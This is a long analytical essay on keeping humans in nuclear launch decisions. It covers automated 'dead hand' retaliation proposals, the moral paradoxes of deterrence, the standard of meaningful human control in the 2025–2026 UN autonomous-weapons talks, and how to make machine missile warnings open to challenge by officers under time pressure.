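Requiring a human decider also protects the opponent. If American sensors wrongly report a Russian attack, Russians will survive only if an American doubts the report or decides not to act on it. A Russian leader could telephone the American president to explain or offer a concession, but Schwartz and Horowitz observe that nobody can bargain with a computer in the same way. Shanahan adds that automation would be especially destabilizing if a country could also track its rival's missile submarines, because each side would then have more reason to strike first.

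An opponent can't easily confirm that a human makes the launch decision, and a rash leader might be more dangerous than a cautious machine. An opponent might also see a human's reluctance to launch as a chance to strike first, particularly if a surprise attack could kill the one person who has to decide.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggest an automated alternative to a human decider. They warn that new weapons are leaving American leaders less time to decide. A submarine's missile takes about 15 minutes to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. Stealthy cruise missiles could disable the command system before a president decides.

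In Lowther and McGiffin's system, the president would decide in peacetime which response fits which kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, judge which approved response applied and direct the forces. They note that this would go well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, because the machine would choose the response based on its own assessment of the threat. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described the idea as giving AI control over the launch button. The president, having set the terms in advance, would have only control by design, and that control would depend on the machine's judgment of whether an attack was real.

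They are more hesitant in the article than its title suggests. They call AI "no panacea" and discuss three other options: mobile missiles that could survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence shows an attack is imminent, and placing American missiles close enough to put the enemy under the same time pressure. They say their main concern is not which option the United States picks.

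O'Brien thinks the threat from hypersonic gliders is exaggerated. He says Russia's Avangard, a glider launched on a missile, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ICBM and so gives leaders more time. But AI Frontiers says such gliders cut the decision time to single-digit minutes because they get much closer before anyone detects them. The two claims may be about different sensors. Satellites should see the heat of the launch as usual, while ground radars may pick up the low-flying glider very late. The president would then get an early warning but late confirmation, which is a poor reason to let a machine act on the warning alone.

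O'Brien has no new answer to cruise missiles fired at Washington from a nearby submarine, a danger he says is decades old. He is more convincing when he argues that a country can prepare for its leader's death without relying on a machine. It could set up mobile command posts, or send its submarines out with a "letter of last resort", the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for submarine commanders in case the government is destroyed.

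Submarines can still retaliate after an attack, so a machine's speed matters mainly for launching silo missiles on warning, when a false alarm is also most dangerous.

A rough calculation shows how reliable the machine would have to be. Suppose the chance of a surprise strike on the leadership is one in 10,000 each year, and automatic retaliation would halve it. The machine would then prevent one war every 20,000 years on average. If a war it started by mistake would be just as bad, it would have to make that mistake less than once in 20,000 years to do more good than harm. To show with 95% confidence that it met this standard, engineers would need to run it for about 60,000 years without a false launch. Leaders could reduce the risk by switching it on only in a crisis, but that is when sensors and communications are most likely to fail.

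### Is an automatic threat morally different?

Even a perfectly reliable machine would raise a moral question. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention will very probably work, in which case nobody dies. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and protect no one. Three claims about this country all look true, yet they contradict each other:

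- Retaliating would be wrong.
- Forming the intention to retaliate is right, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- Intending to do something that one knows to be wrong is itself wrong.

Kavka rejects the last claim for threats of this kind. An intention usually matters because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention affects other people directly, and if it works the act never happens. Lewis agrees, arguing that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. The philosopher David Gauthier, who frames the problem in terms of rationality, instead rejects the first claim. He argues that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out.

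Other philosophers keep the last claim and conclude that the intention is wrong. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan calls this the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence. He rejects it but thinks there are other strong moral arguments against deterrence.

Kavka also argues that rational and morally good leaders could not form the intention to retaliate, because they know they would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. They would have to corrupt themselves until they were willing to retaliate, or hand the job to a "retaliation-agent", either a vengeful person or a machine. A machine therefore seems to let decent leaders make a terrible threat without corrupting themselves.

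Douglas Lackey argued that setting up an automatic retaliator has the same moral status as intending to retaliate, and that both are wrong. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka accepts that the two may be equivalent but doubts that either must be wrong. The machine has no intentions, and the person who sets it up intends to prevent an attack while accepting a risk of starting a physical process that ends in mass killing. Kavka thinks that whether this risk is justified depends mainly on the possible harms and benefits and how likely they are.

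Gerald Dworkin objected that it matters how the device works. He compared two imaginary defenses that deflect incoming missiles. One can only send them back to where they came from, while the other can send them anywhere, and its owner chooses enemy cities. Dworkin thought only the first was permissible, because the owner of the second puts civilians at risk as a means of deterrence. Kavka replied that we may learn something about the owners' values from the difference, but that both devices could be permissible if they were very unlikely to cause actual harm and the benefit was large enough.

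If Kavka is right, an automatic threat is not necessarily worse than a human one while deterrence works. But if deterrence fails, a machine that nobody can stop removes the last chance not to retaliate. A leader who sincerely intended to retaliate can still refuse, and by Kavka's reasoning would be right to do so.

Kavka's example also assumes that retaliation follows only a real attack. An actual machine would retaliate when its sensors reported an attack, so his calculation would have to include false alarms, which could easily reverse the result.

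Lewis doubts that American deterrence fits the paradox. A country might deter an attack simply by leaving the attacker unsure what the survivors would do. Its leaders would then need neither a machine nor a sincere intention to commit a massacre.

### Do people fear an automated threat more?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin controls the launch, and in the other, an AI system launches automatically when Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Western intelligence confirms that the AI system is on.

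Participants estimated how likely Russia would be to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help cross it. Each person in the two public studies read one version, while the members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
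| Did it reduce support for crossing the line? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when Putin controlled the launch. The automated version included the stark statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this statement from the later studies, which may be why the effect on support was weaker in the second study.

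The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more cautious without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. In a sample this small, nine percentage points is only about ten people.

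Automating the threat also had less effect than making it explicit. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study, reports that replacing a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons with an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control increased the same MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18. A leader could therefore get about two-thirds of the total effect without giving up control.

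These results come only from Britain and concern an imaginary crisis. The scenario also removed the main practical difficulty, which is convincing an enemy that the system is on. Putin was using the threat to protect an invasion, so the results are weak evidence of whether an American dead hand would deter a strike on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that countries should not build such systems, but they worry that some leaders will be tempted.

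### Would any government build one?

AI Frontiers considers it very unlikely that leaders would let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders tend to trust their own judgment and would not give away the most important decision of their lives. Voters would probably punish anyone who suggested it, and dictators are even less willing to share power. Armed forces want AI for jobs they find difficult, such as tracking thousands of moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Lin also writes that no one has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision.

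Lowther and McGiffin came close to proposing that a machine make launch decisions, though their hedging supports Lin. The Soviet Union built most of such a system. Leaders who expect to die in the first minutes of a war lose little personal power by delegating launch decisions that would follow their deaths. A secret nuclear program might not appear in published procurement requests. Delegation is improbable in ordinary circumstances, but more plausible for a government that fears a surprise attack on its leadership.

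AI Frontiers is more persuasive about the dangers that remain when leaders keep the decision. Rivals who believe the winner of an AI race will gain a permanent advantage may feel less secure the more they spend on AI. Deepfakes and faulty analysis could mislead them about each other, and AI-guided weapons could leave them less time to think. People under such pressure tend to seize on the first idea they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and had time to discard them.

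A ban on automatic launch would not help in any of these cases, because a human would make the final decision. AI Frontiers also expresses confidence that leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgment. But a leader who based that judgment on a machine's report would have no reason to notice a conflict between the two.

### Where each reason requires a human

The table shows where in the decision chain each reason requires a person, and whether it would be enough for a president to approve a conclusion machines had reached.

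| Reason for a human decider | Stage that needs a human | Is a final signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Warning and assessment, with the power to stop what follows | No |
| Answerability | Decision | Yes, if it is enough to know whom to blame. Fair blame also requires real control |
| Moral judgment | Options and decision | No, unless the signer understands the likely deaths and can refuse |
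| Legal authority | Decision | Usually |
| Democratic consent | Planning and decision | No, by Scarry's standard |
| Reluctance | Decision, order and execution | Only if the signer has a real chance to refuse |
| Opponents' safety | Assessment and decision | No, unless the signer can question the warning and opponents can reach the signer |

The reasons for requiring a human decider would support different arrangements if machines became much better than people at recognizing an attack. A government that cared only about errors might then remove officers from the assessment, because they would dismiss more real attacks than false alarms. It could still require the president's approval for legal reasons and accountability. But the president would have to accept or reject the warning without an officer's assessment of it, which leaves little room for moral judgment about the evidence.

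Better warnings would not settle how to respond to a real attack, however. Even if a machine correctly detects incoming missiles, the president might be right not to kill millions of people in return. Kavka's argument depends on that possibility. Greater accuracy therefore weakens the case for having a human assess the warning much more than the case for having a human decide how to respond.

A president's reluctance to launch weakens deterrence, however accurate launch decisions are, because an enemy who counts on mercy has less to fear. Accountability can also conflict with catching errors, since blame is easiest to assign when one person decides, but several people with separate information are more likely to notice a mistake.

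## Whether "meaningful human control" fits nuclear use

Most of the reasons for wanting a human to make the decision require that person to do more than formally approve it. Since 2013, people who work on autonomous weapons have been trying to define how much more, under the name "meaningful human control". They were thinking of drones and robotic guns, so the standard needs some adapting to apply to a president.

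### Three versions of the standard

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. As Amoroso and colleagues explain, the group wanted to distinguish meaningful control from perfunctory control. It set three requirements for each individual attack. First, the people responsible should know the situation around the target, why the system suggested that target, and what the weapon will do. Second, a human should start the attack with a deliberate action. Third, the people responsible should be accountable for the result. The first requirement matters most, because a person without that information could still meet the other two.

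The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a more practical approach in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It asked governments to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of operation, and the situations of use. It also said a person should supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. Much of this is control by design. A commander who sets a gun to fire only at incoming missiles, for one hour, over an empty stretch of sea, can predict fairly well what it will hit.

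The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what makes control meaningful in the first place. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) builds on a theory of free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. They set two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
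- Tracing: it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

The "system" here includes people as well as machines. Having a person in the loop at the moment of action is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition.

### A launch that passes one test and fails another

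Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data and reports a 97% probability of attack. A second program drafts a retaliatory strike on 200 military targets and estimates four million deaths. No officer reviews either result. The president has seven minutes to decide, reads a one-page summary and approves the strike. The alarm was false, because the sensors had picked up an unfamiliar type of research rocket.

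Tracking is about whether a good reason not to launch would have changed the outcome if there had been one, and that depends on the reason.

| Reason not to launch | What it would take to stop the launch | Does tracking hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor has a fault that the software recognizes | The software lowers its score before anyone calls the president | Yes |
| The rocket is unlike any in the training data | Someone doubts a high score without seeing the data behind it | No |
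| The missile is real, but its crew launched it by accident | Someone considers what the other government intended | Only if the president or an adviser thinks of it |
| The strike would kill too many people | The president reads the estimate and refuses | Yes, if the estimate is accurate |
| The other government calls to explain | The call gets through before the order goes out | Only with luck |

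The system can also respond to the facts without any help from the president. Suppose the software reports an attack in 99% of real attacks and in 2% of harmless events that look suspicious. The president then approves two-thirds of the proposed strikes, whether or not the alarm is real. The country would retaliate after 66% of real attacks and 1.3% of harmless events. A launch is about 50 times as likely after a real attack as after a harmless event, but the ratio would be the same if the software launched by itself. The president's decisions reduce the number of launches but don't make the system any better at distinguishing real attacks from harmless events.

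Adding an officer who can inspect the sensor data and exposes nine out of ten false alarms raises the ratio to about 500 to one, assuming the officer never dismisses a real attack. The officer contributes to tracking, while the president still only approves what arrives.

It is also unclear whose reasons the system should track. If the president wants revenge whatever the consequences, a system that carries it out tracks the president's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mean moral reasons, which should exclude such revenge, but somebody has to decide which reasons are moral. In a nuclear war, the people with the strongest reasons against a strike live in the target country and have no part in the system.

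Tracing requires at least one person to both understand the system and recognize their own responsibility for its effects. The president knows who will be held responsible and understands roughly what nuclear weapons do, but does not know how the warning program makes mistakes. The engineers understand those mistakes well, but they may never have expected a score to go straight to the president, and may not consider themselves responsible for a war. Combining what the president and the engineers know does not satisfy the condition, since one person has to meet both parts.

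That person doesn't have to be the president, though. A defense secretary who studied the error rates, approved the software and accepted responsibility for it two years before the alarm could satisfy tracing, even if the person who ordered the launch lacked the right understanding.

An automatic retaliation system could also pass this test if the leader who switched it on understood it. It would do worse on tracking, because it could respond only to the reasons its designers had foreseen. The theory therefore supports a human decider only indirectly, as the best available way for a system to respond to reasons its designers did not foresee.

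### Control over advice

Amoroso and colleagues argue that the standard of meaningful human control should cover decision-support systems as well as weapons, drawing on nuclear early warning and reports about AI targeting in Gaza. The main danger with an autonomous weapon is that it uses force wrongly, while the main danger with decision support is that it misinforms people, who then use force wrongly.

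They start from the ICRC's limits and write a parallel requirement for advice. Human decision-makers must be in a position to do four things. The president in the example does badly on most of them:

| Requirement | The president in the example |
|---|---|
| Assess whether the machine's inferences are true | Sees a score, but none of the data behind it |
| Form a considered, well-informed judgment of its recommendations | Has seven minutes and one source of information |
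| Weigh the likely effects of acting on them | Has an estimate of deaths, but cannot check it |
| Filter the machine's information and advice | Can reject the whole plan, but has no basis for rejecting part of it |

Amoroso and colleagues call such an arrangement a "procedural façade of control". They argue that even in decision support, where a person always has the last word, a human must be able to catch the machine's failures, because the last word is no safeguard if that person has no chance to check the advice.

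The phrase "in a position to" is the weak point in their requirement. A button marked "show sensor data" would put the president in a position to assess the warning if the phrase is read loosely, but no president could meet a strict reading, because presidents have always relied on others to examine the evidence. The requirement makes more sense if it applies to everyone on the call together rather than to one person.

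Their practical proposals face the same shortage of time. They want designers to slow the process down where people make high-stakes judgments, commanders to set out who is responsible for what, and trainers to teach skepticism as well as procedure. A warning crew could do all of this, but during a missile alert, a deliberate two-minute pause would use up more than a quarter of a president's seven-minute window. Taken seriously, the requirement for meaningful human control is an argument against planning to launch under attack, and better software would not solve the problem.

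They also think existing international law can already be read as requiring this kind of control. A state may use force in self-defense only if it is necessary and proportionate, and leaders who can't tell whether an attack is real can hardly judge what is necessary. The law is less clear about honest mistakes. Lawyers have asked, mostly in connection with cyberattacks, whether a state that sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack has an excuse for striking back. If a sincere belief were enough, a government would have little legal reason to check its warning software, but if the belief also had to be reasonable, the quality of human control could decide the case.

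### What changes when the weapon is nuclear

The autonomous weapons debate assumes that a weapon will be used many times, so a commander can study how a drone performed and tighten its limits before the next use. A president may make only one nuclear decision, with no earlier ones to learn from. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so the ICRC's limits on duration would not help after launch. They could still apply to the software, for example by requiring a person to decide every few hours whether an automated recommendation system stays on during a crisis.

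The decider is also a head of state, with far less supervision than a drone operator and far more room for moral judgment. A drone operator has superiors who write the rules, check the work and can remove the operator from duty. An American president has nobody above them in the chain of command and may have had very little practice. Unlike the operator, though, the president can telephone the enemy's leader or ask whether the war is worth fighting.

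Article 36's requirement that people know why a system has suggested each target is also hard to apply to nuclear use. A president who approves a plan with hundreds of targets relies on planners and lawyers who examined them years ago. The requirement is more useful if divided, so that planners must understand each target and the president must understand the plan. Otherwise, one could conclude that no president has ever had meaningful control over a large nuclear strike. Under the divided requirement, the president would need to know when somebody last checked the targets and what has changed since.

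Another difference is that the standard is partly meant to keep force within the law, but using nuclear weapons may be unlawful however carefully someone decides. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that nuclear use would generally violate the law of armed conflict. Amoroso and colleagues describe extreme self-defense, with a state's survival at stake, as the only exception. The court was more hesitant. It said it could not conclude whether even such use would be lawful, and it reached that position only with its president's casting vote. Some opponents of nuclear weapons may also worry that a detailed standard would make nuclear use look respectable, although the same objection applies to coded locks, which few people would remove.

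Secrecy makes the standard hard to check. Governments can describe how they review an ordinary weapon without revealing much, but they keep their alert thresholds and strike plans secret. Outsiders would have to take a government's word that some official understood the software before approving it.

Deterrence gives governments a reason to be vague as well as secret. When a drone operator refuses to fire, the military loses a target, but a president's known reluctance to launch can weaken deterrence. A government might therefore give its president a real chance to say no without publicizing it, so its public commitment to human control would be weaker than its actual practice.

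Several parts of the standard do carry over, because they concern a person's relationship to a machine's conclusion and not the type of weapon:

- Approval is not control if the person approving cannot find out why the machine reached its conclusion.
- Before the system goes into service, at least one named official should understand how it fails and accept responsibility for using it.
- Designers should limit the situations in which software may give advice, as the ICRC would limit those in which a weapon may fire. A program that engineers have tested only on large attacks should not assess a single missile.
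- Users must be able to switch the software off, or ignore it, and still do their jobs.
- Training should prepare them for automation bias.

### The Russian and American objections

Russia has argued in the weapons talks that "meaningful human control" has no clear legal meaning and politicizes the discussion. Russia wants each state to decide what form control should take.

Russia has a point about the law, since no treaty defines "meaningful human control." Diplomats have been cautious even about substitutes for the term. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair of the talks moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on rules for autonomous weapons. In a United Nations transcript of the September 2026 session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair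 acknowledged that some delegations did not think the terms in another paragraph were agreed or had a shared interpretation.

But the laws of war already contain open-ended words. For instance, they forbid attacks that would cause "excessive" harm to civilians, and no treaty defines how much is excessive. Lawyers and commanders have made the word somewhat clearer by arguing over cases. "Meaningful" could become clearer in the same way if states agreed to use it. Russia's objection is therefore a better reason to define the term than to drop it.

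The United States prefers "human judgment" to "human control", and uses the former in its directive on autonomous weapons. The 2018 American paper that called "appropriate" a flexible word also explained this preference. An operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, approving its recommended strikes by reflex.

The directive's focus on human judgment suits the nuclear danger well, because a rushed briefing can weaken the president's judgment while leaving formal control intact. But the directive requires only "appropriate" levels of judgment, and the government could decide that, for a missile alert, a score and seven minutes to consider it are enough.

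In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that the substance of human control matters more than the term, and called for a ban on systems that inherently lack it. By then, the word "meaningful" had disappeared from the negotiating draft. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combines the American term "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control" and puts "context-appropriate" before both.

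### Where the weapons talks stand

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This is a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, the convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Several of those terms describe what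 an official would need to satisfy the tracing condition.

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the US and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. That requirement was probably the closest the UN text came to a rule on decision support.

In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. When the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held its review conference in Geneva the following month, most members wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Russia opposed the word "negotiate" and reportedly also "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference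 ended early on November 21 with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome: two more years of talks, a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably.

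The December 2025 draft mentions neither decision-support systems nor nuclear weapons. The definition the experts adopted in September covers a combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". On the most natural reading, this definition excludes a program that advises a president. It would also exclude the launch in the example, because missile crews still turn their keys by hand.

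EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points to a wider reading of the definition of an autonomous weapon. Earlier drafts required the parts of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated", but the new text requires only that they operate together. Sensors and analysis software might then count as parts of an autonomous weapon just because they can feed into one, and governments might have to review their legality. The chair said the change made no real difference. Even on the wider reading, the chain must end in an autonomous weapon, so the definition could cover a "dead hand" that launches by itself, but not warning software that informs a president.

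A nuclear "dead hand" would also have to fall under a convention on conventional weapons, and Russia and the United States could each veto any attempt to make that explicit. According to Human Rights Watch, negotiators narrowed the scope of the September text from international law in general to humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight. This leaves out the law of self-defense, which governs whether a state may strike at all. The omission matters for nuclear weapons because retaliating against a false alarm is primarily a mistake about whether the state may strike.

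Amoroso and colleagues suggest raising the extended standard at the nuclear non-proliferation conferences and the summits on military AI and, as a second-best, writing it into national doctrine and military manuals. The 2026 non-proliferation conference ended without any text on human control. American doctrine is also unsettled. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering that the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons be updated within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua on the Washington Post's findings. By late September the government had not published a new version. The existing directive covers only weapons, so even if the update keeps the language about human judgment, it will not apply to software that advises a president unless the Pentagon also widens its scope.

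## Making machine warnings open to challenge

Approving a warning gives an official little control if nobody had a way to show that the warning was wrong. A machine output is contestable if its user can question it, see the grounds for it and change the outcome by challenging it. Researchers developed the idea of contestability mainly for people affected by a computer's decision, such as patients and loan applicants, who have far more time than a warning officer does.

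### What a challenge needs

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) call a patient's bare right to contest an AI diagnosis "empty", because saying "I disagree" achieves nothing without information. They list 13 things the patient should be able to find out, about the data, possible bias, the system's performance, and the division of work between software and staff. Several would apply to a missile warning almost unchanged: the key inputs, how testers measured the system's performance, the alternatives and their probabilities, and what would lead to a reconsideration.

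Most submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics treated contesting a decision as a kind of appeal, made after the decision, according to *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021). Nobody can appeal against a nuclear launch, so any challenge to a warning has to come before it. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) argues that people should be able to intervene throughout a system's life, starting with its design. It also cites Sarra's argument that a human in the loop is not enough without an exchange of arguments about the particular case. An officer who can only press "confirm" or "reject" has no such exchange.

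Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out which arguments should succeed. In their notation, a program raises an alarm when

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the set of readings the program received, p̂ is its learned estimate of the probability, and τ is the threshold that somebody chose. They set aside disputes over the threshold, which depends on the decision-maker's values. Three kinds of evidence remain:

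- Wrong inputs: the readings are false, like those from the training tape in 1979.
- Conflicting models: another program with equally good support gives a different answer.
- Neglected evidence: a fact that the program did not consider would overturn the result.

On October 5, 1960, evidence that the warning system did not use helped to expose a false alarm. *Man and Machine* (2013) describes an American radar warning whose level indicated a 99.9% likelihood of attack. By most accounts, the radar had detected the rising moon, and officers doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

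Freiesleben and colleagues think such evidence can justify reversing a loan decision. A warning officer should be more cautious about rejecting a warning. If two programs disagree about whether an attack is happening, the officer has reason to report less confidence, but the program that reports an attack may still be right.

### Six requirements for a warning officer

The table adapts these ideas to an officer with two minutes to report. The times are illustrative.

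| The officer needs | What would provide it | Seconds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A feed from each sensor, with the part that triggered the alarm marked | 40 | Designers remove the feed, or crews forget how to read it |
| Stated uncertainty | A score for each sensor, with past error rates | 5 | The officer reads 97% as certainty |
| Grounds for the output | The readings that mattered most, and what would change the result | 15 | A plausible explanation makes a wrong result more convincing |
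| An independent source | A call to a radar site, or a second program from another team | 40 | Both sources share data or training |
| Authority to object | A standing rule that the officer may lower the reported confidence | 0 | The officer fears the consequences |
| A route to the leader | An open line and a fixed place in the report for objections | 15 | Someone leaves the objection out of a summary, or it arrives too late |

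The total is 115 seconds, so one slow phone call would use up the margin.

Without the raw data, the officer can judge a warning only by the program's reputation. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) points out that leaders could ask a human analyst to explain a conclusion and challenge the analyst's logic and data, which might be harder with a fully computerized system.

AI can help officers challenge a warning. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual readings, which can suggest a faulty sensor. She also reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. If such a tool marks doubtful tracks, it gives the officer a reason to question an alarm. But if it deletes them, the officer never sees them and can't challenge a wrong deletion.

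Stating a machine's uncertainty helps only if the people using it know how to respond. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence helped them decide when to rely on it, though they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends training industrial operators to interpret uncertainty, and advises them to trigger a safety barrier when uncertainty is high. A warning officer has no equally safe option, because raising a false alarm or dismissing a real attack could be disastrous. Training for warning officers therefore has to cover what to report when the evidence is unclear.

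Alfrink and colleagues describe an independent check that passes decisions through a second automated system outside the organization and sends disagreements to a person. The two systems can run at the same time, so the check adds only the seconds needed to read the result. But if both were trained on the same simulated missiles, their agreement adds little evidence that a warning is correct.

An operator's objection also has to appear with the alarm wherever the alarm is sent. In 1983, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, but the computer had already sent it to them. A better system would show the alarm and the objection on the same screen.

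*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* proposes machines that explain their reasoning step by step and assess the grounds of a challenge. Such a machine could be useful to an analyst with a whole day to work. During an alert, a program that assessed challenges to its own output might lead an officer to drop a correct doubt, so the objection should go to a person.

### When explanations make people trust a wrong answer

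Common explanation tools for learned programs estimate how the output would change if the inputs were slightly different. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that these tools can show only that a program makes errors somewhere near the case in question. For example, if an explanation indicates that a dimmer heat signal would have raised the program's estimate of the probability of a missile launch, the program is probably wrong about some readings, because that relationship is implausible. It could still be right about this one. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, add that people may be unable to audit the basis of a military model's decisions with high confidence.

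Even an explanation that exposes a mistake may not help. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a systematically biased AI model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some explanations plainly showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density. According to Healthcare Dive, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the lost points, a change that was not statistically significant. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them.

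*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested AI explanations on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school entrance exam. People judging beer reviews were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. For beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes.

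Users may like an AI's explanations without weighing them. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed explanations and looked at them, but accepted the AI's advice about as often as before. The explanations seem to have reassured participants regardless of their content.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This favors a display that marks a few seconds of infrared data over one that explains in a paragraph why the program inferred an attack.

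### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Cognitive forcing is a design that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think for themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, with examples such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. For a warning officer, the most relevant version hides the program's conclusion until the officer has recorded their own.

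*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people. Participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to request the suggestion.

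In cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw its suggestion immediately and 27% for people with a forcing design. Forcing reduced the share who followed the AI's mistake from 64% to 48%, but people still did worse than if they had never seen the wrong advice.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured how many seconds forcing adds to a decision. In the second of its two experiments, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, some with timers on the screen. The table shows the average time per puzzle and how often people followed advice that was wrong or second-best.

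| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 76 seconds, 41% | 41 seconds, 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 seconds, 36% | 55 seconds, 44% |

Time pressure made people follow more bad advice, especially when they saw the advice before giving their own answer. Under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer, which is more than a tenth of the two minutes a warning officer has.

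In both studies, forcing people to think for themselves made little difference to overall accuracy. The AI was usually right, and people who think for themselves probably reject some good advice along with the bad. Forcing could help more in missile warning, because on a calm day most alarms are false even from an excellent system. In a crisis, when a real attack is more likely, rejecting good advice would do more harm.

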